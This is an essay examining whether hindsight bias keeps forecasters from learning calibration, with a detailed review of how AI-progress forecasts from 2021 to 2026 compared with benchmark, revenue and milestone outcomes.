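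Such a cycle would help explain why overconfidence persists despite years of feedback. It would also mean that we could not tell from even a strong correlation between hindsight bias and overconfidence how much of the overconfidence comes from false memories, because a person could show a lot of hindsight bias just from being overconfident from the start.

### What a decisive experiment would measure

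To test whether hindsight bias keeps people from learning to be better calibrated, researchers would need to vary the bias and then measure how well calibrated people's next forecasts are. No experiment described here did both. Moore and Schatz measured later confidence but not hindsight bias, while Anderson measured hindsight bias but not later forecasts.

A suitable experiment would start with overconfident people, so that they have something to correct. They would give probabilities for a few dozen events and learn the outcomes, preferably after a long enough delay to forget some of their numbers. A randomly chosen half would see their original forecasts beside the outcomes, while the rest would see the same outcomes but have to recall their forecasts. Everyone would then forecast a new set of events.

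The events would have to be varied enough that knowing how one turned out is little help in predicting the next. Otherwise people could become better calibrated just by learning more about the subject, as the people who studied the sugar content of foods may have done. The researchers would also need to score accuracy and calibration separately.

An experiment's chance of detecting an effect depends on the number of forecasts each person makes as well as the number of people. Suppose that people's true overconfidence varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that seeing the old forecasts reduces it by 5 points. If each person forecasts 40 new and unrelated events, the researchers would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only five forecasts each, they would need about 375 people in each group.

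The three views of hindsight bias predict different results:

| View | Effect of seeing one's original forecasts |
|---|---|
| Hindsight bias prevents calibration learning | Less overconfidence about new events |
| Hindsight bias is a harmless by-product of learning | No difference |
| Large surprises survive hindsight | Less overconfidence, but mainly after mild or easily explained surprises |

The researchers should also record how surprised people were by each outcome and, for those who had to recall their forecasts, what they remembered. If people who saw their original forecasts became better calibrated only when they felt surprised, that would support Fischhoff's view that people revise because they are surprised. If they improved whether or not they felt surprised, the result would be more like Moore and Schatz's Study 2, in which people responded to their errors but not to the feeling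 of surprise.

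## What AI forecasters predicted before and after each surprise

Forecasts about AI are a rough substitute for the experiment that nobody has run. Since 2021, forecasters have registered numerical predictions about AI systems, seen the results, and made new predictions about the same kinds of task. If they learned anything about their own judgment from the surprises, their later errors should be smaller and no longer all in the same direction.

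The direction of forecasting errors matters because a good median estimate should be too low about as often as it is too high. Six unrelated estimates will all miss on the same side only about once in 32 tries. But AI results are related, since one strong new model can raise scores on many tests at once. Five forecasts for the same year that are all too low may therefore be closer to one mistake than to five.

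Smaller errors can mislead too, because once a model has scored 50% on a test, everybody can start the next forecast from 50%. A forecaster who expected a gain of 6 points, saw a gain of 43, and still expects 6 next time has learned the new score but not that they misjudged the pace of progress.

### Language models

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

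*Language models surprised us*, by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper in Planned Obsolescence, describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran that summer on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Two of the questions were about benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from high school math contests. The other, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects.

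The best model scored about 7% on MATH when the benchmark came out in January 2021. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. On MMLU, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it reached 68%, which they had also thought very unlikely.

The MATH result came from a single paper on a model called Minerva, published one day before the deadline. If it had come out two days later, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 13% would have looked too high. But the timing doesn't fully explain the error, because the forecasters had also predicted 52% for 2025, a level that models nearly reached three years early.

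The contest also had two questions on computer vision. Progress fell short of the forecast on one of them, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures. The large forecasting errors were on language and mathematics.

Steinhardt had been even further off. In 2021 he was surprised that anyone would predict 52% on MATH by 2025, and he was not sure his own range would have reached 50%. In July 2022, after seeing the results, he registered forecasts for June 2023. The MATH score landed at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU score landed at the 66th percentile.

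One result was slightly above Steinhardt's forecast and the other slightly below, and neither would have shocked him. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he compared these forecasts with several others for the same date and found that he and Metaculus had done best. This is what learning from a surprise should look like, though two results are very little evidence. The percentiles do not show what he changed. He may have raised his estimate of the pace of progress, or kept much the same estimate and widened the range around it. Either would have improved his calibration if his earlier range was too narrow.

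### Surveys of AI researchers

Steinhardt knew he had been wrong and was going to score himself. Most AI researchers never register forecasts, so the best record of what they expected comes from surveys run by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In 2016 she asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing an essay for a high school history class.

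In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded these predictions seven years later and judged them "just right". By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median date and six later. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure it would do by then. They had also predicted 2023 for the history essay, the same year Alexander gives.

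Cotra and Piper read the same survey less favorably. They agreed that the researchers were reasonably well calibrated overall, but noticed that progress had been slower than predicted in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. Alexander's grades fit this pattern. The milestones reached early include transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions, and the overdue ones include winning at StarCraft and folding laundry. The errors canceled out over the whole list, but the researchers had still underestimated progress in language, where the next surprises came.

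Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, shortly before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. According to Alexander, ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed. The researchers' median estimates had put those five milestones four, five, five, nine and ten years away. They had also moved their estimate for the history essay from 2023 to 2025.

Alexander counted nine milestones that had come earlier than researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted and none that had come later. But none could have been late when he was writing in 2023, because the researchers' earliest median date was 2024. Three of the nine had happened before the survey began, including a poker program's victory over champions in 2019. Grace kept them in so that the questions would match those from 2016.

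The researchers' forecasts were still poor. Alexander found that they had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. Excluding the three that had already happened, at least five of the other 29 tasks arrived that early, when a well-calibrated group would have expected fewer than three.

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast for the median milestone moved three years further into the future. The researchers as a group had not kept up with events, but this doesn't show that individuals had forgotten what they knew in 2016, because only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered the first survey.

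*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a third survey, from the fall of 2023, in which researchers' answers to two very broad questions changed a lot after ChatGPT. The first asked when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, that date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. The second asked about the full automation of every occupation, and the date for a 50% chance moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023.

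The researchers changed their forecasts for specific tasks much less. Of the 32 milestones in both surveys, they gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Since a year had also passed, the expected wait shrank by about two years. That seems small compared with the errors of four to ten years on the tasks ChatGPT had just done, although nobody yet knew how much the forecasts for the unfinished tasks should change.

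Researchers may not have thought carefully about their broad answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely machines were to outperform people at everything by a given year, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Others were asked for the year that matched a given probability, and their answers implied 17. The difference in wording cannot explain the shift since 2022, because even 34 years was less than the combined figure of 37 from the earlier survey. But since wording can halve the answer, a shift of 13 years is weak evidence that people had revised a worked-out view of the technology.

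### A tournament with experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists. It came soon after the MATH surprise and asked about the same benchmarks, so it offers an early test of whether others had adjusted as Steinhardt had.

By 2025 the organizers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the AI results that occurred. Superforecasters had given 9.3% to the result on MATH, and specialists in AI had given it 21.4%. The corresponding figures were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, and 2.3% and 8.6% for the gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International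 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

Both groups expected too little progress, but the superforecasters were much further off. Their four probabilities add up to about 15 bits of surprisal, compared with 9 for the specialists. If the four results were independent, the specialists' forecasts would have made them about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. The results were related, so the true gap is smaller. Planned Obsolescence reports Steinhardt's view that the machine learning researchers in this tournament had done reasonably well on MATH and MMLU, which is plausible since events given a 21% or 25% chance are not very surprising.

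These forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The forecasters also overestimated, by a factor of at least 30, how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

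Across all the scored questions, though, superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group. Individual members of both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. The organizers attribute this failure partly to questions about slow-moving quantities and about unlikely events that did not happen, so the result does not mean that a trend line would have predicted the AI results.

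### Reasoning models and the forecasts for 2025

The next surprise came from reasoning models, which work through a long series of steps before answering. In December 2024, OpenAI announced one called o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from about 2% to about 24%. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems released less than two months earlier.

The group AI Digest was running a forecasting survey at the time. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and collected predictions from 421 people about the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI later scored the predictions in a joint analysis with the organizers.

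The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. The forecasters were nearly as close on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, where they expected 1.1 and the best model reached 1.13. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, and the result was 80.9%. Their forecasts were too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% against 72.6%), and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% against 82%).

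The median FrontierMath forecast doesn't measure how much o3 changed anyone's mind, because it combines forecasts made before o3 was announced with forecasts made after. Someone who gave the median forecast in early December was predicting a rise of 38 points, while someone who gave it in January was predicting a rise of 16.

The participants were also unusual. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. They may have been accurate because they already expected fast progress, in which case they had little to learn from o3.

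Their forecasts about the world outside the benchmarks were less accurate. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion, when Epoch AI estimates the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters said they expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling Epoch AI's estimate gives only $19.2 billion.

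They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for the models' ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these three median forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

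Cotra came third in this contest. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, she scored the predictions she had registered about a week before the o3 announcement. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had predicted $17 billion in revenue, not much more than the median forecaster did.

A group that expected even faster progress made a larger error in the same direction. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised the estimate to 75%.

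By the beginning of 2026, the people who followed AI most closely had slightly overestimated progress on some benchmarks, underestimated it on others, and greatly underestimated sales.

### The surprises of 2026

This balance did not last. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a "time horizon" of 24 hours, up from just under five. The time horizon, which the research group METR measures, is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. By early March she thought her forecast was clearly too cautious.

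She had also listed five tasks she was about 80% sure AI would manage by the end of the year, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her interim scores, which she worked out with much help from two AI models. As she had expected, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also produced a passable visual novel. She could not tell whether it could organize a child's birthday party, and it was far from being able to organize a wedding.

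Of the five tasks she had given a 20% chance, she thought AI had met one in spirit: it had found results good enough for a top mathematics journal, though it hadn't written them up well. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect one in five. But four and a half months remained, and she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. In January, some people whose views she respected had told her that her forecasts were probably too bullish.

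The AI Futures Project had a similar year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected over the previous few months. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. They called this level of acceleration "very unexpected" and calculated that it was five months ahead of their own scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI would outperform teams of the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, they all thought this would probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed AI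 development.

The writer Benjamin Todd made the broadest comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

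In August 2025, Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 would be 32%, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

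A forecast for December 31 can prove too low by July, but nobody can tell whether it was too high until the year is over. Todd and Cotra both reviewed forecasts before the deadline, so they were bound to find underestimates first. This timing does little to explain a forecast of 32% when the score is already 94%. But some overestimates may not have shown up yet, and Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in total AI revenue may be one. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or economic growth.

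AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. For the next survey, conducted in late 2024 and described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, Todd reports a median of about 2054. The two figures may reflect different ways of combining the researchers' answers, but there is no sign that another year of rapid progress had brought the expected date closer.

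The expert panel's 2025 forecast was closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of the panel's results gives a figure of 20% for AI substantially helping with a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who had predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

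These results also changed the mind of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Epoch AI had quoted him as saying that models were becoming impressive quickly but useful slowly, and earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason.

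### Which groups improved

In the table below, "too slow" means that the forecaster expected less progress than there was.

| Forecaster and subject | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, MATH in June 2022 | Mid-2021 | 13% | 50% | Too slow |
| Hypermind, MMLU in June 2022 | Mid-2021 | 57% | 68% | Too slow |
| Surveyed researchers, five tasks | Summer 2022 | 4 to 10 years | About 3 months | Too slow |
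| Steinhardt, MATH in June 2023 | July 2022 | A range | 41st percentile of the range | Slightly too fast |
| Steinhardt, MMLU in June 2023 | July 2022 | A range | 66th percentile of the range | Slightly too slow |
| Superforecasters, Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| AI specialists, same question | 2022 | 8.6% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey, FrontierMath at end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
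| AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified at end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey, AI revenue at end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*, measured progress in 2025 | 2025 | Scenario's pace | About 65% of that pace | Too fast |
| Todd, FrontierMath at end of 2026 | August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Cotra, ten tasks by end of 2026 | January 2026 | About 80% or 20% each | Milestones 30–50% faster than predicted by August | Too slow |

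Steinhardt's forecasts show the clearest improvement, because the same person forecast the same benchmarks and was first badly wrong and then about right. The earlier evidence is informal, however, since in 2021 he recorded his reaction to other people's forecasts rather than a full forecast of his own. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected two mistakes at the end of 2025. His estimate that AI would complete six-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October, when most of the panel's estimates had long been out of date.

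Who was forecasting seems to have mattered more than how many surprises they had seen. AI specialists did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament and again in Todd's comparison, but this shows only that they knew more about AI or had a better sense of its pace, not that they had improved. The good forecasts for 2025 from AI Digest's readers don't show improvement either. In the FrontierMath forecasts in the table, AI Digest's respondents expected 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting at least six months after them and for a date a year later, expected only 32%, and most of his panel expected less. The groups may have disagreed about the best score at the time. Still, if surprises were steadily making forecasters better, the later forecast should have been more accurate.

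Superforecasters have the weakest record. They underestimated the pace of progress in 2021, in 2022 and in the forecasts that Todd scored, although each group was made up of largely different people. After ChatGPT, the researchers in Grace's surveys gave much earlier dates for their broadest predictions, but changed their predictions about particular tasks much less.

The AI Futures Project and Cotra are harder to judge. They mostly overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026, so they at least didn't make the same error every time. Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because a forecaster who can predict that the next revision will be toward an earlier date should make that revision now. The outcome of Patel's new forecast isn't known yet.

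Only the expert panel has published a comparison of the same large group before and after a run of surprises. In 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The superforecasters' median date for AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all their non-physical work was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' median of 2050.

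The superforecasters had changed their views more than the experts had, but that doesn't show that their forecasts had become more accurate. One question in the same survey provided an early test of accuracy. The panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. Also in April, Kokotajlo and Lifland were using doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months for METR's measure, which would have given between 5.5 and 6.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

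## Whether hindsight bias explains the repeated AI misses

Superforecasters underestimated AI in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and hindsight bias could be the reason. Someone who expected slow progress in 2021 may soon have come to see ChatGPT as an obvious next step, and so kept believing that progress was slow and based the next forecast on that belief.

Something like this may have happened to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey of the panel from November and December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems. In September 2025, the institute had published the AI misses from its 2022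 tournament, so the experts could have known that similar groups' forecasts had been too low on similar tests.

Philip Tetlock's research on political experts also links hindsight bias to a failure to revise beliefs. He called experts "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and "hedgehogs" if they explained most things with one big theory. According to *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by an outcome revised their views by about 59% of the amount that their own earlier probabilities required. Hedgehogs revised theirs by about 19%, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Foxes also showed less hindsight bias. Fischhoff's argument implies this pattern, but attachment to a theory could cause both the bias and the failure to revise.

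Nobody has shown that people forecasting AI misremember what they expected, which is the first step in this explanation. The nearest thing to evidence is that some people have said whether they saw an advance coming, and we can compare those statements with what they wrote beforehand.

### Claims of having seen it coming

In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor lists developments he missed but felt he could have foreseen with a little more effort. One was the "ChatGPT moment", when people who had ignored AI tried a chatbot and suddenly saw where the technology was heading. Another was that companies would routinely connect their AI systems to the internet. Early writers on AI risk had worried about whether a dangerous system could escape from a sealed computer, but as far as Gloor knew, none had pointed out that companies might never seal it.

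Gloor wrote, "Maybe this is hindsight bias," and partly tested the idea. He thought it would have been unfair to expect anyone to describe the ChatGPT moment before the language model GPT-2, but that it was foreseeable as a possibility by the time of GPT-3. He did not claim to have predicted any of this, so any bias would have been in how foreseeable the events now felt to him, which a test of his memory for old forecasts would not detect.

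Kaj Sotala replied that something like Gloor's second example had always been one of his default scenarios. He cited a 2015 paper he wrote with Roman Yampolskiy and a book chapter from 2018. Both discussed the financial incentive to deploy increasingly capable systems, and the 2015 paper argued that this would limit the value of sealing them off. These publications support the main part of his claim. He also had a "distinct memory" of making the same point in online comments, but he couldn't find them. He conceded that he had not foreseen how companies would release their models.

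In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) wrote that the latest language models were not very surprising given his explicit beliefs, but that he still felt surprised at a gut level. He called the feeling "oh, duh", because he seemed to already have the information he needed to expect them. In April 2023, for example, he read a paper in which researchers put 25 AI agents into a game-like town, where the agents held a Valentine's Day party. After reading it, he felt more inclined to think that he was living in a simulation, even though a friend had told him months earlier that AI agents would soon be living in simulations and he had not doubted it.

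Carlsmith's written record only partly supports him. In a 2021 report, he gave a 65% chance that someone would develop advanced AI systems capable of planning and acting by 2070. He expected powerful AI, but a forecast that covers half a century is little evidence of what he expected by 2023. He also suggests that an "oh, duh" outcome may be what a person would have predicted if asked. That is hard to know, because people struggle to ignore an outcome once they know it.

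The most detailed argument over who expected what concerns Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for many years, accused the foundation of letting bad forecasts guide its grants. His two main examples were a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the economy, and Carlsmith's 2021 report, which put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky described his critique of Cotra's report as clearly correct in retrospect and invited people to prove his account wrong.

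Yudkowsky did publish his critique before ChatGPT, and it did say that Cotra's date was too late. But in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander finds that Yudkowsky was right partly for the wrong reason. Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to AI to make Cotra's calculations obsolete, but so far progress has come mostly from scaling up and steadily improving the approach she was measuring.

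Commenters also found a tweet Yudkowsky wrote just after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that merely scaling it up would probably not produce human-level AI, and that getting there would take "surprisingly long from here". He added that parents conceiving that day might have "a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. One commenter generously interpreted this as a median date of late 2028 for AI killing everyone. Because the tweet contains no number, both his supporters and his critics could quote it.

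There was less to argue about where people had given numbers. Yudkowsky had put a 16% chance on AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The researcher Paul Christiano, whose view one commenter took as a stand-in for Open Philanthropy's, had said 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better by one bit of surprisal, but both men had thought the medal unlikely. Yudkowsky also said that superforecasters had given it 1%, but a commenter checked the tournament report and found that they had given it at least 5% by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's later figure, for the result that July, was 2.3%. If Yudkowsky misremembered the forecast, this was reversed hindsight bias, because he recalled it as further from the outcome than it was.

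Two months after ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's report on how quickly AI might take off. A cynic might also suspect that the foundation had waited until short timelines were respectable. Someone who had helped build the report's model replied that the basic argument was already in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Jacob Steinhardt added that Open Philanthropy had paid for his 2021 forecasting contest. As a check, he had worked with some very good forecasters who specialized in AI, and their registered predictions showed that progress had surprised them too.

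In these disputes, people who said they had expected something could usually show at least some evidence that they had, and nobody turned out to have overstated a probability they had given earlier. But people who argue in public about past forecasts know that others will check. Someone who privately decides that ChatGPT was predictable leaves nothing to check.

### When a revision is predictable

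Even if we can't observe what forecasters remember, we can ask whether they revise their forecasts rationally. Carlsmith points out that a rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next revision, although people sometimes claim that anyone who could would already have revised. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that reports the result, should expect to become more confident. The expected change is still zero, because a 99% chance of rising by one point balances a 1% chance of falling by 99 points.

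It is the average expected change that has to be zero. In other words, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is:

current probability = Σ (chance of the evidence × probability after seeing it)

Carlsmith's example uses a future model he calls GPT-6. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is, and at 10% if it isn't. Their risk estimate today should be

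(0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 42%

They will probably revise upward, but only by 8 points, and they have a one-in-five chance of revising downward by 32.

Now suppose the same person, for whom GPT-6 is still a distant idea, guesses that a scary-smart model would raise their estimate only to 20%, so their estimate today is 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and is as smart as they expected, they jump to 50%. This person remembers every forecast perfectly but failed to work out in advance how they would react to something they thought would happen. Carlsmith thinks he has made this mistake himself, and it could produce repeated alarmed revisions without any hindsight bias.

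The same rule limits how often large revisions should occur. A forecaster should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that a probability will grow *x*-fold. If someone at 5% thought it 60% likely that they would later reach 10%, that possibility alone would add 6 points to the average, which is more than 5%. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate of catastrophe soon after he published it, a change that he should have thought less than 50% likely under this rule. He wasn't sure he had seen enough new evidence to justify the change, and allowed that the first number may have been wrong. He argued that even then, it is better to admit the mistake than to hold the new estimate down to look consistent.

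One doubling shows little, and so does a short run of revisions in the same direction. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely and independent, four in a row would agree in direction one time in eight:

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

Revisions toward earlier and later dates need not be equally likely. Suppose that each year a forecaster sees an 80% chance of an ordinary year, which would move their average date for some milestone one year later, and a 20% chance of a breakthrough year, which would move it four years earlier. The expected change is zero, but four delays in a row would happen 41% of the time and four breakthroughs in a row only 0.16% of the time. To judge whether a run of revisions is suspicious, we therefore need to know how large a revision the forecaster expected in each direction, which few AI forecasters have written down.

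Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with an example in which a rational person becomes more worried about something that probably won't happen. A boat is heading down a river, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall in two miles. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so after one mile. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will rise to 10%. Likewise, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should expect to grow somewhat more worried as it approaches. But the rise on the river is only 2 points, and a passenger whose estimate jumped from 8% to 50% on seeing no sign would need another reason.

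Some AI forecasters have revised their forecasts in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found that when the expert panel rated AI's importance a second time, 15% raised their rating by more than one point and 11% lowered it by that much. Some of those changes may be noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Still, an outsider could not have predicted with much confidence which way a particular panelist would move.

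### Explanations that require no memory error

Forecasters who learn the right lesson can still be wrong if AI progress then speeds up. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, and a forecaster knows this. If the best model can now do one-hour tasks, they will predict 3.3-hour tasks in a year. If the doubling time falls to four months, the best model will instead be able to do eight-hour tasks by then. Alexander identifies one such speedup around 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest another in 2026. Neither speedup can explain the misses on MATH and MMLU, which came in 2022.

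A sensible forecaster also won't assume after one fast year that the faster pace will last. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay compared this with interest rates, where market forecasts can seem to move in a predictable direction because the underlying process drifts slowly. Suppose a benchmark score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 40. A cautious forecaster who corrects half of each error will predict rises of 10, 25, 32.5 and 36.25 points over four years. All four forecasts are too low, even though the forecaster remembers each one accurately.

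A forecaster with hindsight bias who remembers only half of each error, but corrects for all of that half, makes exactly the same four forecasts. Nobody could tell from the forecasts alone which of the two forecasters had a faulty memory, so a list of AI misses, however long, can't prove that hindsight bias caused them.

Advances also come in jumps. The LiveCodeBench Pro set on which GPT-5.2 scored 33% had only 15 hard problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which were new. On a test that small, a single good model can overtake a forecast for 2030. Jumps explain why some misses were so large, but they don't easily explain why so many were in the same direction. If forecasters were right to give a jump a 30% chance in any given year, they would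 see jumps three years in a row only about 3% of the time. A longer run would mean they had underestimated how often jumps occur.

Some forecasters had a wrong number in their calculations. Cotra's 2020 report estimated the growth of "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train AI multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. Alexander draws on a later review by John Crox, who compared the estimates with data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold, a difference of about 230-fold over five years. She was close on how much companies would spend. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which she put at 30% a year when it was about 200%.

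Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, and she wrote then that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's updated version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030. One wrong growth rate will make forecasts too low year after year until somebody measures it properly. Hindsight bias might explain why a forecaster doesn't recheck such a number, but Cotra had warned in writing about this one.

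Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated spending on AI training runs. They expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and thought the figure would be $300 million even in 2050. Someone who expects companies to spend so little will underestimate what their models can do. Commenters in the Open Philanthropy dispute noted that Cotra's report had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025. The superforecasters made their error two years after Cotra published that figure, so it looks more like unfamiliarity with the industry than a failure to learn from earlier surprises.

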